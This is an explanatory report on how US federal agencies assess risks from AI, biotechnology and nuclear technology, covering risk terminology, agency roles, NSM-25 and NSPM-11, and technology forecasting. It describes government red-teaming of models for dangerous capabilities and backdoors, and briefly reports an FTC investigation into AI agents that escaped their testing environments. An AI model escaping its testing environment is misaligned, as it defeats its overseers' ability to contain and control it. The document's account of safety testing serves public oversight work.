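# How US federal agencies anticipate and assess threats from advanced computing, biotechnology and nuclear technology

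## The agencies involved and what a threat assessment contains

In federal threat assessment of new technologies, US government agencies try to identify technologies that could do serious harm, judge how great the danger is, and warn the people who can act. Most of the effort goes into three fields. Advanced computing covers artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computers, and quantum computers could one day break much of today's encryption. In biotechnology, some of the methods that help researchers make vaccines could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Nuclear technology is the oldest concern and has the most established institutions.

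Several agencies share the work of assessing these threats. Nuclear weapons physicists work for the Energy Department's laboratories, those who intercept foreign communications work for the National Security Agency, and the small group that tests AI models is in the Commerce Department. Judging whether an AI system would help a terrorist group build a weapon requires expertise from several of these agencies.

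### The parts of a threat assessment

A threat assessment is a reasoned judgement of who could use a technology to do harm, how likely that is and how bad it would be. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has standard definitions for most parts of an assessment. Its *Risk Lexicon* (2010) covers 123 terms, and *Definitions*, a training page from the federal disaster agency FEMA, takes its wording from the lexicon.

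Capability is the skill, equipment, money and other means needed to carry out a particular kind of attack. Intent is the wish to carry it out. In the lexicon, an adversary is someone who has the intent, whether or not they have the capability, and a threat is someone who has both. Vulnerability is a feature of the target that leaves it open to attack. Consequence is the effect of an attack, commonly measured in lives, money, psychological harm and damage to an organisation's ability to do its job.

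Access, meaning whether an adversary can obtain what the attack requires, has no entry in the lexicon and would fall under capability. For new technologies, it is worth assessing separately because access can change overnight, while skill takes years to build. For example, a company can monitor and block users of an AI model available only through its website, but it loses that control once anyone can download the model.

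DHS quantifies a risk as an expected loss, which it calculates by multiplying the probability that someone attempts an attack, the probability that the attempt succeeds, and the consequence if it does. The first probability represents intent and capability together, and the second represents vulnerability.

Suppose a bicycle is locked outside a railway station. With probabilities borrowed from a worked example in the lexicon, there is a 5% chance that someone tries to steal it this month, a 10% chance that the attendant fails to stop the thief, and a 30% chance that the lock fails too. The chance of losing the bicycle is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015, or 0.15%, and if it cost $1,000 the expected loss is $1.50. Without the attendant, the chance of loss is ten times higher, at 1.5%, even though the thief and the bicycle are the same. If the attendant stays but a shop starts selling thieves a cheap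 tool that opens this lock every time, the 30% becomes 100% and the chance of loss rises to 0.5%, purely because of a change in access. If nobody in the town wants to steal bicycles, the chance of loss is zero however bad the lock is.

Real adversaries complicate the calculation because they react to changes in security. With the attendant gone, more thieves will probably try, so the 5% figure no longer holds. A better lock may only send the thief to the next bicycle, an effect DHS calls threat shifting.

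The 5% for bicycles can be estimated from police records. There have been too few catastrophic terrorist attacks to do the same for them, and DHS accepts that precise estimates from past frequency are generally impossible. Analysts instead use subjective probability, an expert's degree of belief given the evidence. Intelligence agencies usually express it in words ranging from "remote" through "even chance" to "almost certain", while other assessors use scores. According to the lexicon, scores from one method cannot be compared with scores from another, so two agencies that both rate something a "medium" risk may not mean the same thing.

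The lexicon strictly defines a threat assessment as covering only who or what might do harm, while a risk assessment also covers vulnerability and consequence. Judging a new technology usually requires both kinds, so a broader sense of "threat assessment" that includes them is more useful here.

### Anticipating, assessing and regulating

Anticipating a threat means noticing a technology before anyone has misused it. Agencies routinely do this through horizon scanning, the search for early signs of trends and technologies that may matter later. This produces a list of things to watch, many of which will turn out not to matter.

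Assessment begins when there is something specific to examine, such as an AI model or a new laboratory method, and ends with a judgement of how likely and how severe the harm would be. Regulation means making binding rules, with penalties for breaking them. An assessor can conclude that a product is dangerous but have no power to keep it off the market.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, contrasts federal testing of AI with that of cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both assesses and regulates cars. It crash-tests them with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. AI developers submit to federal testing by voluntary agreement, and the unit that does the testing writes no binding rules.

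Many of the bodies below are in that position. When the Energy Department set up an Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies in 2023, its director, Helena Fu, did not expect it to regulate. But she said the department could do the science that informs other agencies' rules, according to *Office of Critical and Emerging Technology (OCET)*, a profile by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

### Science agencies, intelligence agencies and regulators

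A science agency finds out what is technically possible. Its staff run experiments and publish much of what they find, so outsiders can check it. An intelligence agency finds out what foreign governments and hostile groups are doing and what they want. Outsiders can rarely check its work, because it depends on sources the agency would lose if their targets learned of them. A regulator has legal power to license, inspect and punish, but only over what Congress has authorized it to regulate.

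These labels describe jobs better than departments, because one department can do several jobs. The Department of Commerce contains both a standards institute that cannot compel anyone and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. The Department of Health and Human Services both funds biomedical research and regulates laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens.

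### The Energy Department and its laboratories

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, 13 of which come under the undersecretary for science and innovation. The department's *Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* page lists AI, biotechnology, quantum science and microelectronics among the laboratories' fields. The Future of Life Institute says the department and its laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists and researchers.

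The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratories. It is responsible for keeping US warheads safe and reliable and for working against the spread of nuclear weapons. The department's *Nuclear Security* explains that since the country stopped underground nuclear tests in the 1990s, NNSA scientists have relied on computer models and non-nuclear experiments to predict how ageing affects a weapon. So the people who can tell whether nuclear information is dangerous also have long experience with some of the world's largest computers.

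### NIST and the Commerce AI center

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. It also houses the government's AI testing unit, the Commerce AI center, which has had three names in three years.

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 1 November 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's notice *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Under that name, its job was to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, and in particular to evaluate the most advanced models. The Department of Commerce's founding release (2023) also lists standards for authenticating AI-generated content among the institute's tasks.

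In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* also changed its mandate. The center would now focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", examine foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors, and resist foreign regulation of American technology that it considered burdensome.

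The center's third name resulted from a presidential order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By the next day NIST's general page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*, and by 12 October the press was calling the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties hardly changed this time. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

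The new name can mislead newcomers because the center tests existing commercial models, while AI developers typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December 2026, and the center's page still lists a "CAISI" assessment among its news. A search for the center's documents therefore needs to cover all three names.

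The center's legal basis is weak. Commerce created it by announcement, and a bill to establish it in law had cleared only the House Science Committee by June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Control of the center is also shifting. Reuters's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. A month later, ABC News described an informal reporting arrangement, with NIST's head also serving as the center's acting director.

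### The security, health and oversight bodies

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. In 2023 it announced an AI Security Center, which studies how attackers could steal or manipulate AI systems and advises companies on defending them. A presidential order gives the NSA's director a role in AI testing.

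The Department of Homeland Security has two relevant bodies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can direct federal civilian agencies to fix security flaws, but it mostly advises the private companies that run power grids and water systems. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which Congress authorized in 2018, is responsible for helping the country detect and prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

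Health and Human Services (HHS) has most of the civilian government's knowledge of disease. Its National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and conducts biomedical research, and its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention registers and inspects laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

The Director of National Intelligence heads the 18 organisations of the intelligence community, including the NSA, and combines their reporting into joint judgements. Congress created the post in 2004. In October 2026, President Trump also put the current director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a White House group on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. The group also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

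The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates research policy. It has no laboratories and mostly produces documents. The September order, for instance, gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and audits all the other agencies. It has a legal right to agency records, and it publishes assessments of new technologies as well as audits. Agencies can reject its recommendations but must explain why to Congress.

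| Body | Expertise | Role | Part of an assessment it informs best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department laboratories and NNSA | Nuclear weapons, large-scale computing, physical and biological science | Maintain the warheads, limit the spread of nuclear weapons, do research | Capability and consequence, above all for nuclear threats |
| NIST and the Commerce AI center | Measurement, testing of AI models | Voluntary standards, unclassified AI evaluations | What an AI model adds to capability |
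| NSA and its AI Security Center | Interception, codes, network defence | Foreign intelligence, protection of sensitive government systems | Intent, and capability in cyberspace |
| CISA | Weaknesses in civilian networks and infrastructure | Directs civilian agencies, advises companies | Vulnerability |
| Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office | Detection of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material | Helps prevent and prepare for attacks | Vulnerability |
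| HHS and NIH | Disease, medicine, laboratory biology | Research, public health, pathogen regulation | Biological capability and consequence |
| Director of National Intelligence | Reporting from all intelligence agencies | Joint judgements for the president and Congress | Intent |
| OSTP | Science policy | Advice and coordination | None directly |
| GAO | Auditing, technology assessment | Oversight for Congress | Whether the agencies did the work |

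### Why the knowledge is split

Much of the division comes from history. Congress placed atomic weapons under civilian control and strict secrecy in 1946, and the expertise has stayed in the weapons laboratories ever since. Modern biology developed in universities and hospitals, largely in the open and often with NIH funding. Code-breaking developed inside the military. AI differs from all of these because private companies build the leading models and know the most about them, so the government has to ask for access.

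The table shows that someone can know how a pathogen spreads without knowing which groups want to use it, and that an analyst who knows a group is looking for help may be unable to judge whether an AI model's answer would work.

Agencies have tried to close the gap through agreements with one another. In November 2024 the Commerce Department's AI center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to run joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which experts test a system by trying to get harmful results from it. The first members listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* included the NSA, CISA, NIH and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department and DOE Sign Memorandum of Understanding* announced a separate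 memorandum between NIST and the Energy Department on joint research and testing of advanced models.

### Classification and security clearances

Secrecy limits what these partners can tell one another. The government classifies, or restricts access to, information whose release would harm national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classification based on the harm officials would expect from a leak: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Nuclear weapons information comes under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act.

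A security clearance is an official decision, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. To see a specific document at that level, the holder must also sign a secrecy agreement and need the information for their work, a condition known as "need to know". The most sensitive intelligence is divided into compartments that require further approval, so two colleagues with Top Secret clearances may still be unable to discuss a report with each other.

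Classification complicates testing when the model belongs to a private company. If the model gives a dangerous answer, the evaluator may not be allowed to explain the danger to the engineer who has to fix it, if that engineer lacks a security clearance. Even the list of test questions can be sensitive, because facts that are harmless individually can become classified when compiled. NIST gives the Commerce AI center the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so a test that draws on weapons secrets needs an agency such as NNSA.

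## Deciding which agency assesses which risk

Presidents have assigned most of these assessments through executive orders and memoranda. A president can issue such a document without Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. Donald Trump has cancelled both of the documents in which Joe Biden assigned the testing of AI models.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the first of them, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. He told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools, covering at least nuclear, biological and chemical threats and threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to study how much AI could help someone make chemical, biological,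 radiological or nuclear weapons.

One part of the order was compulsory for companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models report the results of their own red-team tests to the Commerce Department. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It did not oblige developers to let the government run tests.

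The order left NIST and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security all working on biological risk, with no clear lead. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### National Security Memorandum 25

Section 4.8 of the order called for a separate memorandum on national security, which followed on 24 October 2024. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), usually called NSM-25, gave most kinds of risk a lead agency. The testing assignments are in section 3.3.

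The Commerce AI center became the government's main contact with AI developers. It would lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before their release. Its remit covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" (a model's capacity to act without human direction), but not nuclear risk. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, the center was to test at least two unreleased models. It would check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously by themselves, or automate the building of other models with the same dangerous capabilities.

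The center also had 180 days to publish guidance for developers on measuring these capabilities and checking whether safeguards work. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the center would pass the finding to the developer, along with any advice on reducing the risk.

The NSA had 120 days to build a capacity for rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks.

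The Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, was responsible for nuclear and radiological risk. Radiological risk includes weapons that spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. NNSA also had 120 days, and its instructions were the most detailed in the section. It had to maintain facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests using Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act classifies regardless of who produces it. It needed automated evaluations, an interface for human red-teamers, and legal and technical means to move a company's model to those facilities quickly and securely. By day 180, it was to be completing initial evaluations of frontier models within 30 days of receiving them at a suitable classification level. NNSA would test each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training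 that can bring out abilities the original model does not show.

Responsibility for assessing chemical and biological risk was the least settled. The Commerce AI center led the unclassified tests, but the classified ones did not exist yet. Energy, Homeland Security and the center had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for them. They had to consider how to keep other countries from mistaking the tests for work on new weapons, a particular concern in biology because an international treaty bans biological weapons. Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret results, and Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. The Department of Health and Human Services, despite its knowledge of disease, was included in the roadmap only as one of the unnamed "other relevant agencies".

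Any agency that ran or paid for a safety test of an AI system had to share the results with the Commerce AI center within 30 days after the test ended. The rules on classified information still applied, so the center's staff needed the right clearances to see classified results.

Commerce and Energy each had to send the president a report within 270 days and at least once a year after that. Commerce would summarise the findings of its own and other agencies' assessments and report whether any fixes had worked. Energy would summarise each nuclear and radiological evaluation and recommend corrective action where necessary. Both departments also had to judge whether their testing methods were adequate.

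All of these deadlines fell after Biden left office. The earliest was 21 February 2025, and the first annual reports were due on 21 July, so the work depended on an administration that had already revoked the order that led to it.

### The AI Action Plan and NSPM-11

In July 2025 the new administration published *Winning the Race*, better known as the AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies with no deadlines. It recommends that the Commerce AI center lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, working with agencies that have expertise in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan makes no exception for nuclear risk, which Biden had reserved for Energy. In practice the center would still need Energy's help with anything involving Restricted Data.

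NSM-25 formally remained in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Its text, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The main purpose of NSPM-11 is to speed up the military and intelligence agencies' use of AI while protecting those systems from foreign theft and manipulation, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Trump addressed it to 15 officials, but not to the secretaries of commerce and health, who were both on Biden's list.

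| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact for AI developers | Commerce AI center | No single contact; Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA form partnerships with willing companies |
| Unclassified testing before release | Commerce AI center, on a voluntary basis; at least two models within 180 days | No provision |
| Cyber risk from commercial models | NSA for classified tests, within 120 days; Commerce for unclassified ones | No lead |
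| Nuclear and radiological risk | Energy, through NNSA; capability within 120 days, first evaluations within 180 | No lead |
| Chemical and biological risk, unclassified | Commerce AI center | No lead |
| Chemical and biological risk, classified | Roadmap from Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce within 210 days; Energy pilot within 270 | No lead |
| Sharing of test results | With the Commerce AI center within 30 days | No equivalent; joint exchanges of data and models for the agencies' own missions |
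| Annual reports on model risks | Commerce and Energy, to the president | No equivalent |
| Test methods | Commerce guidance and benchmarks within 180 days | Standard methods from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence within 120 days |
| Test facilities | NNSA infrastructure for nuclear tests | Plan for an AI test range "for national security use cases", if Congress provides the money |
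| Classified annex | Yes | Due within 90 days |

The missing cyber lead matters less than it appears from the table, because an earlier order set up a separate process for models with advanced hacking ability. Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, three days before NSPM-11, and it gives the NSA's director a role in the process (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called parts of the order "a rehash" of proposals in Biden's 2023 order and elsewhere, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*.

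In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, disagree about how much NSPM-11 changed. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, sees a real shift. Biden sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while Trump has brought testing inside the security agencies and made reliability a condition of their contracts. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect national security agencies.

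Horowitz is probably right about military use, since both presidents hold commanders responsible for the AI they employ. For public safety, Nguyen's distinction is more useful, although "in-house" testing does not replace what Biden ordered. An agency that buys a model needs to know whether it works and whether an enemy could sabotage it, while assessing the danger to the public means finding out whether a stranger could use the model to make a weapon, which could be possible even if the model is perfectly reliable. NSM-25 separated the two jobs by leaving tests for the government's own security use to the agencies that wanted the models. The published text of NSPM-11 covers those tests in detail but contains almost nothing about the danger to the public.

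The closest it comes is a provision for joint red-team exercises with AI companies. The exercises may well reveal dangerous capabilities, but their stated purpose is to protect American models from threats such as malicious distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

### The missing public mandate

The published text of NSPM-11 does not name an agency to lead testing of commercial models for nuclear, biological or chemical risk, though that assignment could exist elsewhere.

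The first possibility is the classified annex, which was due by 3 September 2026. The White House could issue it without an announcement, and its contents would stay secret either way. It might return testing for nuclear risks to NNSA, but outsiders could not check. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, so its public text may not have described the full division of labour either.

Congress could also assign the work, but the bill on the Commerce AI center was still at an early stage in June. The Atomic Energy Act gives the Energy Department a central role in controlling Restricted Data, so it is hard to run a serious test of an AI model's nuclear risks without the department. That role does not in itself make the department responsible for testing every new commercial model.

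The AI Action Plan recommends the Commerce AI center as lead, and the rescission clause in NSPM-11 does not mention the plan. The November 2025 order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* still described the administration as implementing the plan. But a recommendation is weaker than an instruction to a named agency with a deadline. The White House task force announced in October has commissioned a report that covers biosecurity, but press accounts of its first meeting mention no assignment of tests. None of these public documents fills the gap, though an unpublished directive might.

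The testing may still be going on. NSPM-11 leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact, so NNSA can examine a model that a company offers it without a presidential memorandum. NIST and the Energy Department have their own agreement on joint testing. The Commerce AI center's task list, which NIST republished under the new name this autumn, still includes biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The rescission removed several public obligations. NSM-25 no longer requires NNSA to evaluate a model within 30 days of receiving it, or other agencies to share their results with the center. It also no longer requires the yearly reports to the president. If an agency quietly gave up this work, a congressional committee could no longer point to a missed deadline under NSM-25, and evaluators can no longer cite it when they need help from a reluctant partner.

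### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) also lists Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a member, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and venture capitalist David Sacks as outside advisers. None of the members named in these reports heads Commerce, Energy or Health and Human Services, the departments with most of the civilian expertise in testing models and judging weapons risks.

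The Super Intelligence Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its charter directs it to "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI) while avoiding overregulation. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group has no statutory authority and no budget. Its recommendations will concern what agencies can do with powers they already hold.

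Some of those powers are considerable. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Stan points out that the force is supposed to coordinate with some of the companies that one of its leaders is investigating. A developer might reasonably hesitate to tell the force about an accident.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report on risks and opportunities. The report is therefore due in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, members agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications,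 and the control and accountability of models, but does not list nuclear risk by name.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Michael will build a system for AI developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord that AI executives signed with Trump in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It carries no penalties, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to sign.

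The force's leaders have warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so any punishment would have to come from an agency that already has the power to impose it. For now the force can coordinate the agencies that assess AI models and has the president's attention, but it does not test models itself.

### Which agency should lead

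Some work will stay with the agencies that do it now, whichever agency leads. Tests that use Restricted Data depend on the Energy Department's weapons scientists, and judgements about what hostile groups want depend on the intelligence agencies. The open question is which agency should deal with the companies, decide what to test first and combine the results.

AI companies have less to fear from the Commerce Department's AI center than from a regulator or a spy agency, because it cannot fine them or refuse them a licence and does not intercept communications. Its tests are unclassified, so its staff can usually explain a model's dangerous answer to the engineer who has to fix it. A general-purpose model may raise cyber, biological and nuclear concerns, and a single contact spares the company separate requests from several agencies. These are strong arguments for using the center while testing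 remains voluntary, because it learns nothing if companies avoid it.

The center's weaknesses are its weak legal basis and its dependence on others for anything secret. Its department also exists partly to promote American business, and the center's mandate includes resisting burdensome foreign rules. If its testers found a leading American model dangerous, foreign regulators could cite the finding to justify such rules.

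The **Department of Energy** has more of the relevant scientific resources than any other candidate. Its laboratories have weapons physicists, biologists, very large computers and secure buildings, so staff could find a dangerous capability, confirm it and keep it secret without leaving the site. The department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) quotes Jill Hruby, who ran NNSA at the time, calling the department and its laboratories "unique among federal agencies in the way we merge science and national security missions". The department is not a neutral source on its own strengths, but the point is sound, especially for nuclear risk.

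Energy is also a major promoter and user of AI, so as lead assessor it would be judging its own partners' products. It is the main department behind the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme to apply AI to scientific research, which NSPM-11 extends to national security missions. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright met representatives of 24 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, in December 2025 to coordinate on the programme. NNSA's partial independence within the department helps a little, although NNSA still answers to the energy secretary.

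The NSA can add knowledge of adversaries. If testers find that a model gives useful help with two kinds of attack, and foreign intelligence shows a hostile group seeking help with one of them, the testers know which to deal with first. The NSA is also used to working secretly and quickly, and it already has a role in the cyber process and in writing test methods. Some of the infrastructure may already exist as well. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) records agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on the Defense Department's classified networks.

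One argument against the NSA is that it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. If a model can find unknown software flaws, the agency might prefer to keep that quiet and use the model itself rather than warn people of the danger. Companies with customers abroad would also have to explain why a spy agency saw their models first. One company, Anthropic, already has poor relations with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. As Nguyen recounts, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It allows temporary exceptions for testing, but a company in such a dispute may not want to volunteer an unreleased model.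 The NSA also has no particular expertise in pathogens.

**An independent body.** The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and makes recommendations, but it does not regulate or promote airlines, so it can criticise the agency that regulates them. Congress could create a similar board for AI, with its own budget and a right to see other agencies' test results. This board would have no AI programme to defend and no use for the dangerous capabilities it found, so it would avoid conflicts of mission better than the other three options. It would also address Horowitz's concern about NSPM-11 that a framework for accountability only works if people trust those who enforce it.

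Creating a new body would also be the slowest option, because Congress would have to pass a law and the body would begin without cleared staff, laboratories or working relationships with developers. It would still have to borrow experts from the Department of Energy for nuclear tests.

Industry could set up its own version sooner. Clayton may allow AI companies to establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, supervises a similar organisation for American stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. An organisation run by AI developers would also need a regulator above it, because otherwise nobody could overrule its judgements of its own members.

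On balance, Biden divided the work well. Companies dealt with the agency they had least reason to avoid, and people who already knew the relevant secrets ran the classified tests. The weakness of this division was that it rested on a presidential memorandum. Congress could write it into law, including the sharing rule and the annual reports, and then only another act of Congress could end it. Moving the lead to Energy would make more sense if classified tests regularly found serious dangers that the unclassified ones had missed, because Commerce would then be combining results that many of its staff could not read.

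## Watching for new technologies and ranking them

Long before anyone can test an AI model or a laboratory method, someone has to notice it is coming and decide it deserves more attention than hundreds of other developments. Federal agencies have tried several ways of doing this, and researchers have measured how well some of them work. Many of the offices that did this work have closed or shrunk.

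### From weak signals to a short list

Around 2009 the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's research directorate asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, how to forecast disruptive technologies. Its committee published two reports in 2010 titled *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*. The committee thought one-off studies went out of date too quickly, so it recommended a standing system that continuously takes in new information. It judged such a system by how much surprise it prevents, since nobody can predict technology exactly.

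The work starts with collecting signals, which are single pieces of evidence that something may be changing. For example, early signals of progress in benchtop DNA synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory, might include a patent application, a start-up's funding round or a conference talk. Many researchers now order DNA from companies that check orders for dangerous sequences, and a good enough benchtop machine could let users bypass that check. The committee wanted sources in many languages because a system that covers only English will miss much of what happens abroad.

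Next, analysts filter out duplicates, hype and anything irrelevant. Suppose they collect 10,000 signals, of which 10 matter. If a good filter keeps 9 of those 10 and removes 95% of the rest, about 500 false leads still remain, so fewer than 2% of the remaining signals matter.

Experts then review the remaining leads, asking whether each technology can work, what obstacles it still faces and who could use it. If they keep 8 of the 9 important signals and reject 95% of the false leads, the short list has about 33 entries, 25 of them false.

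Ranking depends on a technology's impact and on timing, especially how long the agency can wait before acting. Suppose one technology is 12 years away and the defence against it takes 10 years to build, while an equally harmful one is 5 years away but takes only a year to counter. The agency must start work on the first defence within two years and the second within four, so the more distant technology ranks higher. Code-breaking quantum computers are a well-known example of a distant threat that requires early action.

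For each technology near the top of the ranking, analysts set indicators, which are observable events that would mean the threat is getting closer. The committee called them signposts. For the DNA machines, an indicator might be a price that small laboratories can afford, or the sale of a machine without built-in screening. It helps to write indicators down in advance, because people easily explain away a warning sign once it has arrived.

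The last step is to review the list on a schedule, drop entries that have stalled and compare old forecasts with what happened. Without this step, agencies cannot tell which methods or experts to trust, but they are tempted to skip it because it produces no new warnings.

### Expert panels

Expert panels are the oldest method and work best where data are scarce. Before anyone spends money on a proposed device, a physicist can often spot that it would violate a known law of physics. Panels can also weigh classified information if their members have clearances.

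Their members tend to be senior people from established institutions, who may defer to the most famous person in the room or have a stake in their own field. The Research Council's committee warned of bias from age, culture, language, region and experience, and wanted younger and foreign participants. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, deals with deference by having experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. However, the method can push experts to agree for the sake of agreement.

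Full panel studies often take a year or more, which is a long time in AI. The National Academies now also run shorter exercises. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) describes one such exercise, a "rapid expert consultation" on what recent AI advances mean for cybersecurity.

### Papers and patents

Software can process far more documents than a panel of experts can read. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, began a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). Its teams built systems that scanned scientific papers and patents in more than one language, identified technical ideas that were attracting growing interest, and showed analysts the evidence.

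In *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features* (2016), Kathleen McKeown and colleagues described one of these systems, which they had worked on. They used 3.8 million full articles and 48 million basic records, which listed details such as title, authors and citations, to predict which technical terms would become prominent. Predictions from the full articles were better than those from the basic records, even though there were far fewer full articles, and combining the two worked best.

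FUSE measured how much attention a technology got from other researchers, not how dangerous it was. Publications are also late and incomplete evidence, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and weapons programmes and AI companies keep much of their best work secret.

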